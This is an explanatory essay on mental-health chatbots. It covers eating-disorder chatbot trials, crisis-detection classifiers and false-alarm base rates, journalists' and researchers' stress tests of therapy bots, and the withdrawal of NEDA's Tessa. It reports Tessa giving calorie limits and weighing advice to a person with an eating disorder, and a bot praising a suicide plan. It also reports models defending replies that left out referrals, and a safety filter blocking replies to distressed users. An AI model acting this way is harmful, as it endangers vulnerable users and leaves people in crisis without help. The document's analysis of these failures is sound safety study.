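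ED ESSI offers a single session of about 30 minutes in seven parts, and users can only move forward. It first asks about symptoms and explains the effects of starvation, what keeps an eating disorder going and why regular eating helps recovery. After that, it invites the user to set a goal, which has to concern regular eating, such as having breakfast every day. Tessa had asked for a "healthy eating" goal, which someone with an eating disorder can easily take to mean eating less. When ED ESSI detects serious medical or psychiatric danger, it can end the session, direct the user to a hospital and alert their doctor.

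*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 30 patients received the chatbot and another 30 received information sheets on the same topics. The participants were 16 or older and had a range of eating disorders, including anorexia. Lower scores are better on every measure in the table, and the p-value is for a test of whether the two groups changed differently over the whole three months.

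| Average score at the start and at three months | Chatbot | Information sheets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating-disorder symptoms (0 to 6) | 4.0 to 3.1 | 4.0 to 3.7 | .003 |
| Effect on daily life (0 to 48) | 33.6 to 23.6 | 34.7 to 29.6 | .008 |
| Anxiety (0 to 42) | 16.8 to 11.6 | 17.8 to 16.0 | .040 |
| Depression (0 to 42) | 19.0 to 15.4 | 20.2 to 18.7 | .251 |
| Stress (0 to 42) | 21.6 to 18.8 | 22.2 to 20.5 | .575 |

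The trial's abstract lists depression among the benefits, but the table doesn't support that. Depression fell significantly within the chatbot group, while the difference between the groups' changes could easily be due to chance.

By three months, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the 30 people who got the information sheets. This is encouraging, but all 11 people who had not started gave money as a reason, so chance differences in who could afford treatment may explain part of the gap. The extra treatment could also have improved the chatbot group's scores at three months. It is less likely to have affected the one-month results, because about half of each group had started treatment by then. Symptoms had already fallen from 4.0 to 3.5 in the chatbot group, but only to 3.9 in the other.

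This was a small trial in which everyone knew who had received the chatbot, and it excluded patients whose doctors considered them at high medical or psychiatric risk. Still, the participants had the illnesses that Tessa's trial screened out, and a program scripted entirely for people who were ill appears to have helped them.

JEM, another scripted chatbot from Monash, is open to the public without a login, so almost anyone can use it. It offers ten exercises, each less than five minutes long, and information about eating disorders. Users choose an exercise from a menu, and each exercise follows a single fixed sequence. Users can also type, but if the program can't match their text to a prepared answer, it replies that it is "just a simple bot", directs them to the buttons and gives crisis contacts.

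The buttons were partly a response to what users wanted. Beilharz, Sukunesan and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Positive Body Image Chatbot (KIT) With Young People*, showed an early version, then called KIT, to 17 teenagers and eight parents or carers. Most thought buttons were enough. Teenagers said it can be hard to put feelings into words or to know what to ask. Some participants, especially parents, also wanted to type specific questions, though other chatbots had frustrated people in both groups by misunderstanding them.

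*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) covers the first six months of public use in each country. JEM had 6,862 sessions in Australia and 1,332 in Canada, and 230 people completed the main survey. About 57% had come because they thought they might have an eating disorder, and 92% found the information they wanted. People could rate their mood from 0 to 100 immediately before and after an exercise. For the exercise on managing emotions, average depression ratings fell from 49 to 34 in Australia (34 responses) and from 48 to 32 in Canada (44 responses), while happiness ratings barely changed.

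These results are much weaker evidence than those of the ED ESSI trial. The study had no comparison group, the respondents chose to take part, and the ratings cover only the minutes around an exercise. Users reported no harm, but the study relied on surveys and session counts, whereas Tessa's makers found its bad exchanges by reading transcripts. JEM's developers released it without a randomised trial because demand for support was high during the pandemic.

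A narrow design also limits how much a chatbot can help people. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* tested scripted chatbots that did not accept typed answers. Compared with people on a waiting list, users improved in their knowledge and their intention to look after themselves, but not in their belief that they could do it. The researchers think this kind of confidence requires more personal and reflective conversation. ED ESSI had a similar problem. Its users' confidence that they could change rose from 4.9 to 6.5 out of 10 straight after the session, but dropped to 5.3 within a month.

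Buttons can also hide a problem. If someone who intends to stop eating only presses buttons, the program will not praise the plan, but nobody reading the transcript will learn about it.

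## Triggers that look for danger

Tessa's makers switched off the platform's keyword commands but left the crisis module running in case it caught a real emergency. The module went off nine times in almost nine months. At least one was a false alarm, and Chan and colleagues published the exchange.

Tessa had asked the user to recall a conversation that included negative talk about bodies and to say how they might respond next time. The user wrote that they would let their mind move on and recognise that "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations." This was close to an ideal answer, but the phrase "hurting myself" set off the crisis module, so Tessa asked about recent thoughts of suicide. When the user said no, Tessa replied that this was good to hear and asked whether they wanted to stop talking. The user said no again. The conversation looped for ten more lines until the user wrote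 "I broke the bot", left and did not return.

Most of the damage came from the program's lack of a working way back to the course. If it had returned there after the mistaken alarm, the user would have faced only one odd question. The module also came from X2AI's general platform, where "hurting myself" may well be a useful warning. But a body-image course teaches people that harsh self-talk does harm, so users who are learning the lesson are likely to write that phrase.

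### How a program decides that someone is in danger

A keyword list is the simplest kind of trigger. The program compares each message with a list of words and phrases, and any match starts the crisis module. The check is instant, and anyone can read the list to see what it covers. But the check ignores the words around a match, and it misses a user who writes "I'm tired of all this". Adding phrases catches more people in danger but also produces more false alarms.

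Tessa's keywords triggered only nine alarms among 2,409 users. In NEDA's screening questionnaire, 37% of respondents reported recent suicidal thoughts. The keywords probably missed some users with such thoughts, but nobody can calculate how many, because Tessa's users were a different group and might not have mentioned these thoughts in a course on body image.

Developers train a machine-learned classifier on many messages that people have labelled as dangerous or safe, so that it can score new messages for danger. They then choose a threshold, and any message that scores above it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold, like lengthening a keyword list, makes more messages raise an alarm.

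*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a generative mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, uses two classifiers in sequence. The first turns each message into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can flag a message that resembles known warnings but shares no words with them. It flags messages liberally, so a slower language model then checks the flagged ones to remove false alarms.

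*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, another generative chatbot. After each conversation ends, a language model reviews all of it. The model has far more context than a single message, but the alert goes out only when the user has finished talking. During the conversation, Sona has instructions to ask a direct safety question if several indirect signs appear together, such as hopelessness and withdrawal from other people.

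Chatbots also respond to alarms differently. Sona alerts clinicians, who try to phone the user. Ash shows a banner with crisis contacts and monitors its own replies more strictly for up to five turns. Someone who tells Ash about suicidal thoughts from years ago might therefore see an unnecessary banner but can keep talking, whereas Tessa's crisis module took over the conversation.

In 2026, OpenAI added a feature that lets ChatGPT users name a trusted person for the program to contact if the user is in distress. The user has to set this up, and Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may struggle to do so.

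### The BBC's test of Woebot and Wysa

In December 2018, the BBC technology reporter Geoff White tested Woebot and Wysa by posing as a 12-year-old who was being sexually abused. Neither app told him to seek emergency help. Woebot said it was sorry and that the message showed how much the user cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful". *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?* calls this reply extremely inappropriate. When White added that he was scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought to be more balanced.

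Rewriting a negative thought is a standard CBT exercise, and it can help someone who exaggerates how badly things are going. But this child's thought was accurate, and the danger came from another person. A practitioner would have stopped the exercise at once. Woebot followed a decision tree with exercises for low mood and anxiety, and the child's message didn't trigger a different response.

An earlier Woebot trial handled emergencies with instructions at the start. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* reports that the program told participants a psychologist was monitoring the trial, though not in real time, and encouraged them to call 911 in an emergency. That advice depends on the user recognising an emergency and feeling able to call, so it suits the young adults in the trial much better than a frightened 12-year-old.

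The apps also missed signs of eating disorders and drug use. HerFamily, an Irish parenting site, reports that one description of eating-disorder behaviour got the reply "Sounds like a lot going on!" Anne Longfield, then Children's Commissioner for England, said the apps were not fit for purpose and should recognise "a clear breach of law or safeguarding of children" and flag it for a person to deal with. The child psychotherapist Adele Braun compares the apps with human services, which she says must act under UK law when a young person discloses a significant risk of harm.

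Woebot's makers updated the software and added a check that users were over 18. Touchkin, which makes Wysa, also promised an update but defended promoting the app to teenagers. It said it could ensure that Wysa would not increase the risk of self-harm even when the app misclassified a message. An NHS trust in London that had been recommending Wysa for children said it would do more testing.

Touchkin's defence does not address the BBC's test, because an app can leave the risk of self-harm unchanged and still fail a child who needs protection from someone else. Woebot's age check clarified who the app was for but did not help it recognise abuse, which adults also disclose. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a later trial report, describes referral prompts in Woebot for users who disclosed risk. Wysa remained available, and Common Sense Media included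 it in the 2026 assessment of mental-health apps.

A journalist's test with a handful of messages showed that a crisis module finds only the dangers its developers prepared it for, though so small a test can't show how often an app fails. More recently, Common Sense Media (2025) found the same problem in general-purpose chatbots. They had become significantly better at responding to suicidal thoughts, which their makers had concentrated on, but they still consistently failed to recognise warning signs of other conditions common among teenagers.

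### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 20 come from people in danger. If its classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, it catches 18 of the 20. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980 messages, or about 100. Only 18 of the roughly 118 alarms, or about 15%, are true.

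The share of messages that come from people in danger is the base rate, *b*. In general:

**share of alarms that are true = (b × sensitivity) ÷ [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]**

An alarm that is right 15% of the time may be acceptable. The chance that a given message came from someone in danger is 0.2% before the alarm and about 76 times as high after it. That justifies a gentle question or a banner, but it would be a poor reason to send the police to someone's home, because about 85 of every 100 visits would be mistakes.

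A new group of users can change both the base rate and the sensitivity. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In the middle column, ten times as many messages come from people in danger. In the last column, these people also express themselves in ways that were rare in the classifier's training data, so its sensitivity falls to 50%.

| Per 10,000 messages | Original users | More users in danger | More users in danger, unfamiliar wording |
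|---|---|---|---|
| From people in danger | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Caught | 18 | 180 | 100 |
| Missed | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| False alarms | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15% | 65% | 51% |

An operator who looked only at the alarms would think the classifier had improved, because about half of them are now true, up from 15%. But missed cases have risen from two to 100. Missed cases trigger no alarm, so the operator can find them only by checking conversations the classifier passed as safe.

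The Sona study shows how much the base rate depends on who is recruited. In its first phase, 13% of 624 adults reported that in the previous two weeks they had thought about hurting themselves or being better off dead. The next phase admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the share rose to 20.5% of 650. The share of messages that mention such thoughts would be much lower than these shares of people.

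Glasner and colleagues, who wrote the study for Sona's developer, also tested its classifier on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It caught all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged only two of 309 safe ones. But if only 20 of every 10,000 conversations involved danger, the same error rate would produce about 65 false alarms for every 20 correct ones.

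The test was also easier than real use because the safe group excluded conversations with weaker warning signs. In the study itself, clinicians completed 71 follow-up assessments after alerts from the classifier or the questionnaire, and they found no suicide risk in 42% of them. Some of those alerts may still have been correct, since people can feel better by the time a clinician calls or choose not to confide in a stranger.

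### Indirect signs of danger

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that chatbots agreed with experts about very high and very low suicide risk but not about the levels between them. One of those studies put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. All three declined to answer the questions that experts rated most dangerous. For questions rated low, medium or high risk, whether the chatbots answered did not clearly depend on the rating. In another study, chatbots underrated the most urgent cases among military veterans and overrated the least urgent. One of them recommended hospital for every veteran.

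Those studies used older models, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for advice on sensitive conversations, had psychologists hold long conversations with leading chatbots. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder, said in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that many did fairly well with explicit risk, but almost all struggled with subtler signs. They did worse on eating disorders, and their advice tended to deteriorate in long conversations.

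A request for practical help can also hide distress. In Transluce's 2026 simulations, most models helped with farewell notes and other writing tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). The models seem to treat the message as a writing task.

Chatbots can also miss danger when young people use euphemisms. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten therapy chatbots with fictional teenagers. All ten opposed a boy's plan to try cocaine. But when a depressed girl said she wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, three supported the idea, apparently without recognising that she might mean suicide. A classifier trained on examples from adults who describe their feelings plainly could easily make the same mistake.

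*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of general-purpose and companion chatbots, notes that most studies send them single messages written by researchers. People in real conversations are less predictable. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, therefore took a random sample of 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A separate language model flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a real risk in 80.

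Even if all 456 catches were correct, the classifier found at most about 85% of the real cases in the flagged group. Ash's conversational model still gave crisis contacts in 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. This is much stronger evidence than a test with invented messages, but the clinicians did not review the 19,200 conversations that the separate model left unflagged, and some of those may contain more missed cases.

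One Ash user invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how serious they were. Later, the user wrote only in code. The classifier missed these messages because they didn't explicitly mention self-harm or suicide, but the conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis contacts. No keyword list could have included that user's symbols in advance.

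### Recognising danger and acting on it

A chatbot can recognise danger and still respond badly. Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski published a test of 29 chatbots in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They sent each chatbot increasingly alarming messages modelled on a standard suicide-risk scale, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. They checked whether the chatbot urged the user to see a specialist, gave the right emergency number and was clear about its limits.

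Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that none of 29 chatbots, 24 for mental health and five general-purpose, responded adequately. Fifteen were marginal and 14 were inadequate. One answered "I think I will do it" with "It's great to see that you're determined!" and asked to hear more about the plan. Tessa made the same kind of mistake when it praised a user who planned not to eat.

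But 23 of the 29 apps did advise emergency care, so most recognised at some point that the user was in danger. Eighteen of those 23 gave telephone numbers for another country, usually the United States. Even after the researchers supplied their location, only just over half of the apps gave the right number. A correct list of numbers and a question about the user's location might fix that, but a better classifier would not. Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention cautioned that the scripted messages may not resemble what people in crisis write, but the apps should still have given the right number.

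Newer models are better at recognising distress, but many still give incomplete help. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported for TIME that chatbots spot distress well but often fail to refer users to resources. Nix was almost certainly describing *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which appeared the same month with the same finding. The team works for Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

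Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with a checklist of what a good reply should do. Three AI models marked the replies of 25 leading models against the checklists. Of the replies that met every item about recognising the crisis, 35.3% missed at least one item about connecting the user with help. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

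Most replies that missed an item still offered some help, though TIME's summary could suggest otherwise. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete cases and found that 94.5% gave the user some way to reach a person, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered nothing. Most of the incomplete replies were too general or left out a step that the clinicians wanted for that user.

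The 25 models fully recognised the crisis in about 68% of the conversations scored on both recognition and action, and about 65% of the replies that did so also included every step towards help. Only about 44% of replies in these conversations therefore did both completely. The typical model met 94.5% of the items about avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those about calming the situation. A test that looked only for harmful statements would have missed most of these failures.

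The models often seemed able to produce the missing advice. Rein and colleagues showed them their own incomplete replies beside replies that met the missing checklist item, and asked which was better to send. The models usually chose their own, even though they could identify the complete reply when told what to look for. Sometimes their output defended leaving out the referral. The clinicians' checklists are also open to question, because longer replies tended to score higher and the scores matched clinicians' overall judgement only weakly.

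One model in the study had a safety filter that blocked its reply entirely in 7.5% of conversations. It did so in 34.2% of those where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those where the user was planning suicide. The filter could therefore leave an agitated person who was in no immediate danger without a reply, yet each blocked reply would pass a benchmark that rewards refusal.

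## Generated answers added to a scripted chatbot: the withdrawal of Tessa

When Chan and colleagues repaired Tessa in 2020, people had written every line it could send. By May 2023, when NEDA withdrew it, Tessa could also write its own answers to users' questions, because the company that ran it had added a generative feature. NEDA and the company still disagree about who knew of the feature and what it covered.

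### From launch to withdrawal

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. In *National Eating Disorders Association takes its AI chatbot offline*, Thorbecke reports that the charity's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later called the launch "quiet". The developer, X2AI, by then trading as Cass, ran the program for NEDA at no charge.

Later that year Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, as The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, describes the change as part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature". The upgrade allowed a generative model to write answers to questions the script couldn't handle, where previously Tessa could only reply that it had no good answer.

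In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran a Massachusetts eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods and to choose something like fruit when she was hungry between meals. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says that NEDA reported another problem early in 2023, this time with an answer from the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it right away. He would not describe the answer, citing a user's privacy, and Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

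Meanwhile, the staff of NEDA's helpline were forming a union. The NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), a case record from the federal board that oversees union elections, shows that they filed their petition on 4 January 2023 and won the 17 March count by four votes to none. The staff notified NEDA on 27 March that the result was official. Four days later, NEDA told them it would close the helpline and their jobs would end in June.

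NPR's broadcast of the story on 24 May prompted Sharon Maxwell to try the chatbot. Maxwell is an eating-disorder consultant who had long had anorexia herself. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, asked for its tips on healthy eating habits, and then asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder". Tessa said yes, and during the 35-minute conversation it recommended a weekly weight-loss target, a calorie limit and regular weighing.

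Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram on Monday 29 May. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA officials called her account a lie in a post that they deleted after she sent screenshots. *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of how organisations come to abandon automated systems, attributes the accusation to a NEDA vice president. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

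### What NEDA knew about the upgrade

Thompson says that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. She told TheWrap (*Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*) that Cass had agreed to run the body-image course with "zero opportunity for generative programming". Rauws says that NEDA's contract covered the change. Both could be right, because the contract may have allowed upgrades in general terms and Cass could then have made one without telling NEDA. Neither side appears to have released the contract.

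Statements made that May make it believable that NEDA did not know about the generative feature. In WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had led Tessa's trial but no longer had any part in its development, still said that the program had a limited set of responses and could not "go off the rails". Thompson, too, first defended Tessa as a "closed product". Someone who knew about the feature would have been unlikely to choose a defence that Cass could disprove in one sentence.

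Some evidence points the other way. If Rauws is right about the incident in early 2023, somebody at NEDA had already read a generated answer and objected to it, perhaps without realising that a model had written it. NEDA's announcement to staff in March also called Tessa "AI-assisted technology", but that description would fit the old tone classifier just as well.

Cass was slow to explain what had happened. According to Thompson, Rauws said in the first days that the company was still trying to determine how "a closed system" had delivered such content. When a reporter for The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) asked whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, Rauws said only that some of the company's chatbots used generative AI. He confirmed the following week that Tessa did.

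### Who wrote the snack advice

Rauws says the snack advice was "pre-scripted language" and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it and that it was never part of their program. Ostroff suspected that NEDA had either written the lines itself or released the chatbot without testing it.

Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft could both be telling the truth if the text came from elsewhere on Cass's platform. Clients could have the company's general chatbot, Tess, adapted for their own purposes. One American health system used it to support weight-management goals among adolescents with signs of prediabetes, according to *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, a report of a 2018 trial. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* lists a prewritten module called "Depression diet", with 27 messages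 of eating tips and other nutrition information.

Advice to swap crisps for fruit would be ordinary in either setting, but no published evidence connects these modules to Ostroff's screenshots. Tessa's makers switched off everything except the course and the crisis module in 2020, so the platform's other text could have reached Ostroff only if somebody had switched it back on, perhaps by accident during the upgrade.

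### Why ordinary dieting advice does harm here

Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that the advice Maxwell received is generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but wrong for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. An eating disorder often already involves strict rules about food and constant checking of the body. A calorie limit adds another rule to follow or to beat by eating even less, and regular weighing adds a source of dread. People who are underweight cannot safely lose weight. Treatment usually aims to get patients eating regularly instead of restricting their food.

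*Private Yet Social* (2024), a study of how people with eating disorders use language-model chatbots, also says that recording food or exercise is harmless or useful for most people but can reinforce the illness in this group. Maxwell said that everything Tessa suggested had helped cause her own eating disorder, which began in childhood.

A general-purpose language model tends to give this advice because its answers resemble the text it has learned from or been given, and most writing on healthy weight loss is for the general public. KFF Health News reports that about 9% of Americans have an eating disorder at some time in their lives, so an answer meant for the average reader will suit most people who ask. But on NEDA's website the same question came from a very different group of people, which is an example of distribution shift. Most of the adults who took the site's screening questionnaire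 screened positive for an eating disorder.

Rauws said in Cass's defence that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers. In this case Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider. Restricting the sources keeps out quackery, but even sound weight-loss advice is written for people who should lose weight. The disclaimer is meant for people who have a provider to consult, and very few of those who screened positive were in treatment for an eating disorder.

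Tessa also received a strong hint about who was asking, since Maxwell mentioned her eating disorder in the question. Cass has not said which model it used or what instructions the model had, so it is unclear why the hint made no difference.

A check on outgoing messages might have stopped the reply. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) proposes a filter in which the model writes an answer followed by a verdict on whether that answer is safe. The software discards the answer if the verdict is unfavourable or unreadable, and a separate scan looks for dieting terms and calorie figures. The filter stopped every unsafe prompt in tests, but the prompts were synthetic and may be easier to catch than what real users type. The scan would probably have caught Tessa's replies to Maxwell, whether a person or a model wrote them, but it could easily have missed the snack advice, which mentioned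 neither calories nor weight.

### The "bad actors"

Thompson at first blamed people trying to trick the program. She told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% and that Cass had seen behaviour suggesting "nefarious activity from bad actors".

An attack is not needed to explain the known replies, though some people may well have attacked Tessa that week. Maxwell asked no trick questions. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, asked Tessa questions that her own patients had asked her, and she also got weight-loss tips. Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice* quotes her screenshots, which closely match what Maxwell reported.

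Cass later attributed the traffic to news stories, which had drawn people to the site, and said many of them had tested Tessa with questions about weight loss and healthy eating. Anyone who runs a chatbot for an eating-disorder charity should expect the same questions from people who are ill, even if these visitors may have been trying to get it to give a bad answer.

### Testing the 0.1% figure

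Thompson also said that the "off messaging" had occurred only 0.1% of the time in over 25,000 messages, or about 25 times. Cass counted these messages, which included instructions to reduce calories.

Suppose that every message has the same 0.1% chance of being off-message, independently of the others. The chance that a conversation with 20 messages from Tessa contains at least one is then:

**1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%**

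That is one conversation in 50. At that rate, if each of the nearly 70,000 people who used NEDA's helpline in 2022 had talked to Tessa once instead, about 1,400 would have received at least one off-message reply.

The rate of bad replies among Tessa's own messages was probably higher than 0.1%, because the 25,000 messages "exchanged" may include those that users typed. In the transcripts from 2019 and 2020, the program sent about two-thirds of all messages. If the split was the same, 25 bad replies out of roughly 16,700 would be a rate of 0.15%, and the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation would be about 3%.

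A larger problem is the assumption that all messages carry the same risk. A scripted line about images in the media carries almost none, while an answer to a question about losing weight may carry a lot. The table shows what the 25 messages would mean for someone who asks five questions about weight. It assumes that all 25 were answers to such questions and that each answer is independent. The left-hand column uses invented numbers because nobody has published the real one.

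| Questions about weight among the 25,000 messages | Share that got a harmful answer | Chance of at least one harmful answer in five |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1% | 5% |
| 500 | 5% | 23% |
| 100 | 25% | 76% |

Many people tested Tessa that weekend, so they may have asked a large number of such questions, which would favour the top row. But Maxwell and Conason each got this advice in what seems to have been a single conversation, which would be surprising if the risk per question were only 1%. People who got good answers had less reason to post them, so two screenshots are not enough to establish the rate.

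It is also doubtful that the 25 messages were independent. Maxwell received several pieces of harmful advice in one conversation, and if that was typical, the messages went to far fewer than 25 people. Fewer users would then have received dieting advice, but each of them would have received a lot of it.

Thompson also cited Tessa's earlier record as reassurance. She said that 5,289 people had used it and that NEDA "hadn't seen anything like that", although CNN's figure, which Global News repeats, was 2,500 users. But NEDA had forwarded a complaint from Ostroff seven months earlier that, though milder than Maxwell's, also concerned dieting advice. Even a lack of complaints would prove little, because someone with anorexia who asks how to lose weight and gets an answer may feel that the chatbot has helped.

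### Whether Tessa replaced the helpline

Much of the public anger was about the helpline. Thompson said it was "simply not true" that Tessa was replacing the helpline or that NEDA had ever intended this. The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023) reports her denial alongside a recording of the board chair announcing a "transition to Tessa". WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) quotes a similar notice from March, in which NEDA said it would wind down the helpline and "begin to pivot" to Tessa. On 7 June Thompson said that NEDA had made two separate decisions and that its announcements might have conflated them.

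NEDA told its staff and volunteers that Tessa would follow the helpline, and people who had relied on the helpline would reasonably have gone there. NEDA may never have believed that Tessa, a course on body image, could do the helpline's work, and Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team designed it as a separate resource.

The reasons for the closure are also in dispute. NEDA cited a three-year review, rising demand and legal risk. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts. In an email to volunteers, NEDA's managers said it now counted as a mandated reporter, with a legal duty to report problems such as child abuse, and that this had raised its insurance premiums. The staff believed NEDA was punishing them for forming a union, as one of them wrote in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023). Abbie Harper, a former helpline worker, still held this view in *We Organized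 Our Nonprofit and Lost Our Jobs* (2025).

The NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) records a charge against the charity from 3 April, and a second NLRB file records another from 8 May. The board approved the withdrawal of both charges on 31 May, the day after Tessa went offline, without ruling on either.

Once both the helpline and Tessa were gone, NEDA itself offered no help by phone or online chat, the journalist Elizabeth Meisenzahl reported in The American Prospect. NEDA kept its screening tool and a map of treatment resources, and said it would direct people to Crisis Text Line, a separate charity.

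### A trial of a different program

Thompson defended Tessa by telling The Register that a trial with 700 participants had "proved the system to be helpful and safe". But that trial had tested only the scripted course. In May 2023, NEDA was relying on this evidence even though its visitors were using a version with a generative question-and-answer feature, which no trial had tested.

Some later papers do not distinguish between the two versions. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in eating-disorder care, treats the case as proof that flaws can occur even after validation in randomised trials. They can, but this trial could not have detected a fault in a feature that Cass added afterwards. Reddy and Reddy call Tessa a scripted program and blame harmful templates, while *Private Yet Social* presents it as an example of a language-model chatbot. Sharp and colleagues,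 in their paper on the design of ED ESSI, attribute the weight-loss advice to the new generative feature. Of these explanations, theirs fits Rauws's account best.

If Rauws is right that a person wrote the snack advice, though, the generative feature does not explain it, and removing the feature would have made Tessa safer but still not safe. A NEDA spokesperson told Upworthy Science that Tessa would return once NEDA was confident that it would run with "the rule-based approach as it was designed". Thompson's condition, given in The Wall Street Journal, was that NEDA and the university researchers would first revalidate all the chatbot's content. This was a better condition because it would have covered the scripted lines as well, including any that the researchers had not written.

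Tessa does not appear to have come back, and NEDA does not appear to have published the results of the "complete investigation" it promised on 30 May. Tessa's operator, X2AI, has since closed, according to *Correction* (Fulmer, 2026), a notice about the 2018 Tess trial that lists Rauws among its authors. Fulmer also reports that the trial's transcripts no longer exist, because the company had to keep them for only seven years. If the same rule covered Tessa's conversations from 2022 and 2023, those records should last until at least 2029, but it is not clear who now holds them.

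The logs could show which part of the program produced each reply to Maxwell, where the snack advice came from and whether anyone had really tried to trick the chatbot. They could also show how many people asked about weight between the upgrade and the withdrawal, and how Tessa replied. But they would not record what those people did next, and nobody can now ask the ones who used Tessa anonymously.

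## Language models that imitate a therapist

Cass used a language model in Tessa only for questions the script could not answer. In many other chatbots, a model writes the whole conversation, so it has to sound like a therapist throughout. Current models do this easily, and anyone with a ChatGPT account can set one up to do so by pasting in a paragraph of instructions.

### General training, role prompts and fine-tuning

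Developers train a language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. That text includes self-help advice, descriptions of therapy and threads in which people comfort each other, so the model can produce a therapist's phrases without specific training in therapy. When someone writes that they feel worthless, the model is likely to respond with sympathy and a gentle question.

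A role prompt, a written instruction placed before the conversation that tells the model what part to play, makes the imitation more consistent. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in autumn 2024 Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, gave ChatGPT a popular therapist prompt from Reddit, and the program introduced itself as "Harry, your personal therapist". Other people use ready-made characters. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one on the platform Character.AI that claimed to be a licensed counsellor and had taken part in 40.1 million conversations. An instruction to treat everything it said as fiction appeared in small print at the bottom of the page.

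A prompt influences what a model writes next without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as recorded therapy sessions or dialogues written for the purpose. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College in the US who helps lead the development of the generative chatbot Therabot, told CrisisTalk that a prompt might stay "on the surface", while fine-tuning on expert material affects a model's "core internal working knowledge". This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it isn't evidence that users of a fine-tuned model get better care.

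### What a session transcript leaves out

Suppose a client says they have stopped sleeping and feel like a burden, and the therapist answers, "That sounds very lonely. How long has it been like this?" A transcript would include the question, but not that the therapist was checking for suicide risk, had last week's notes in mind, judged the danger low enough to continue, and would otherwise have phoned the client's doctor. A model trained on the transcript can learn to ask the same question of others who feel like a burden, including someone for whom the therapist would have stopped and arranged urgent care.

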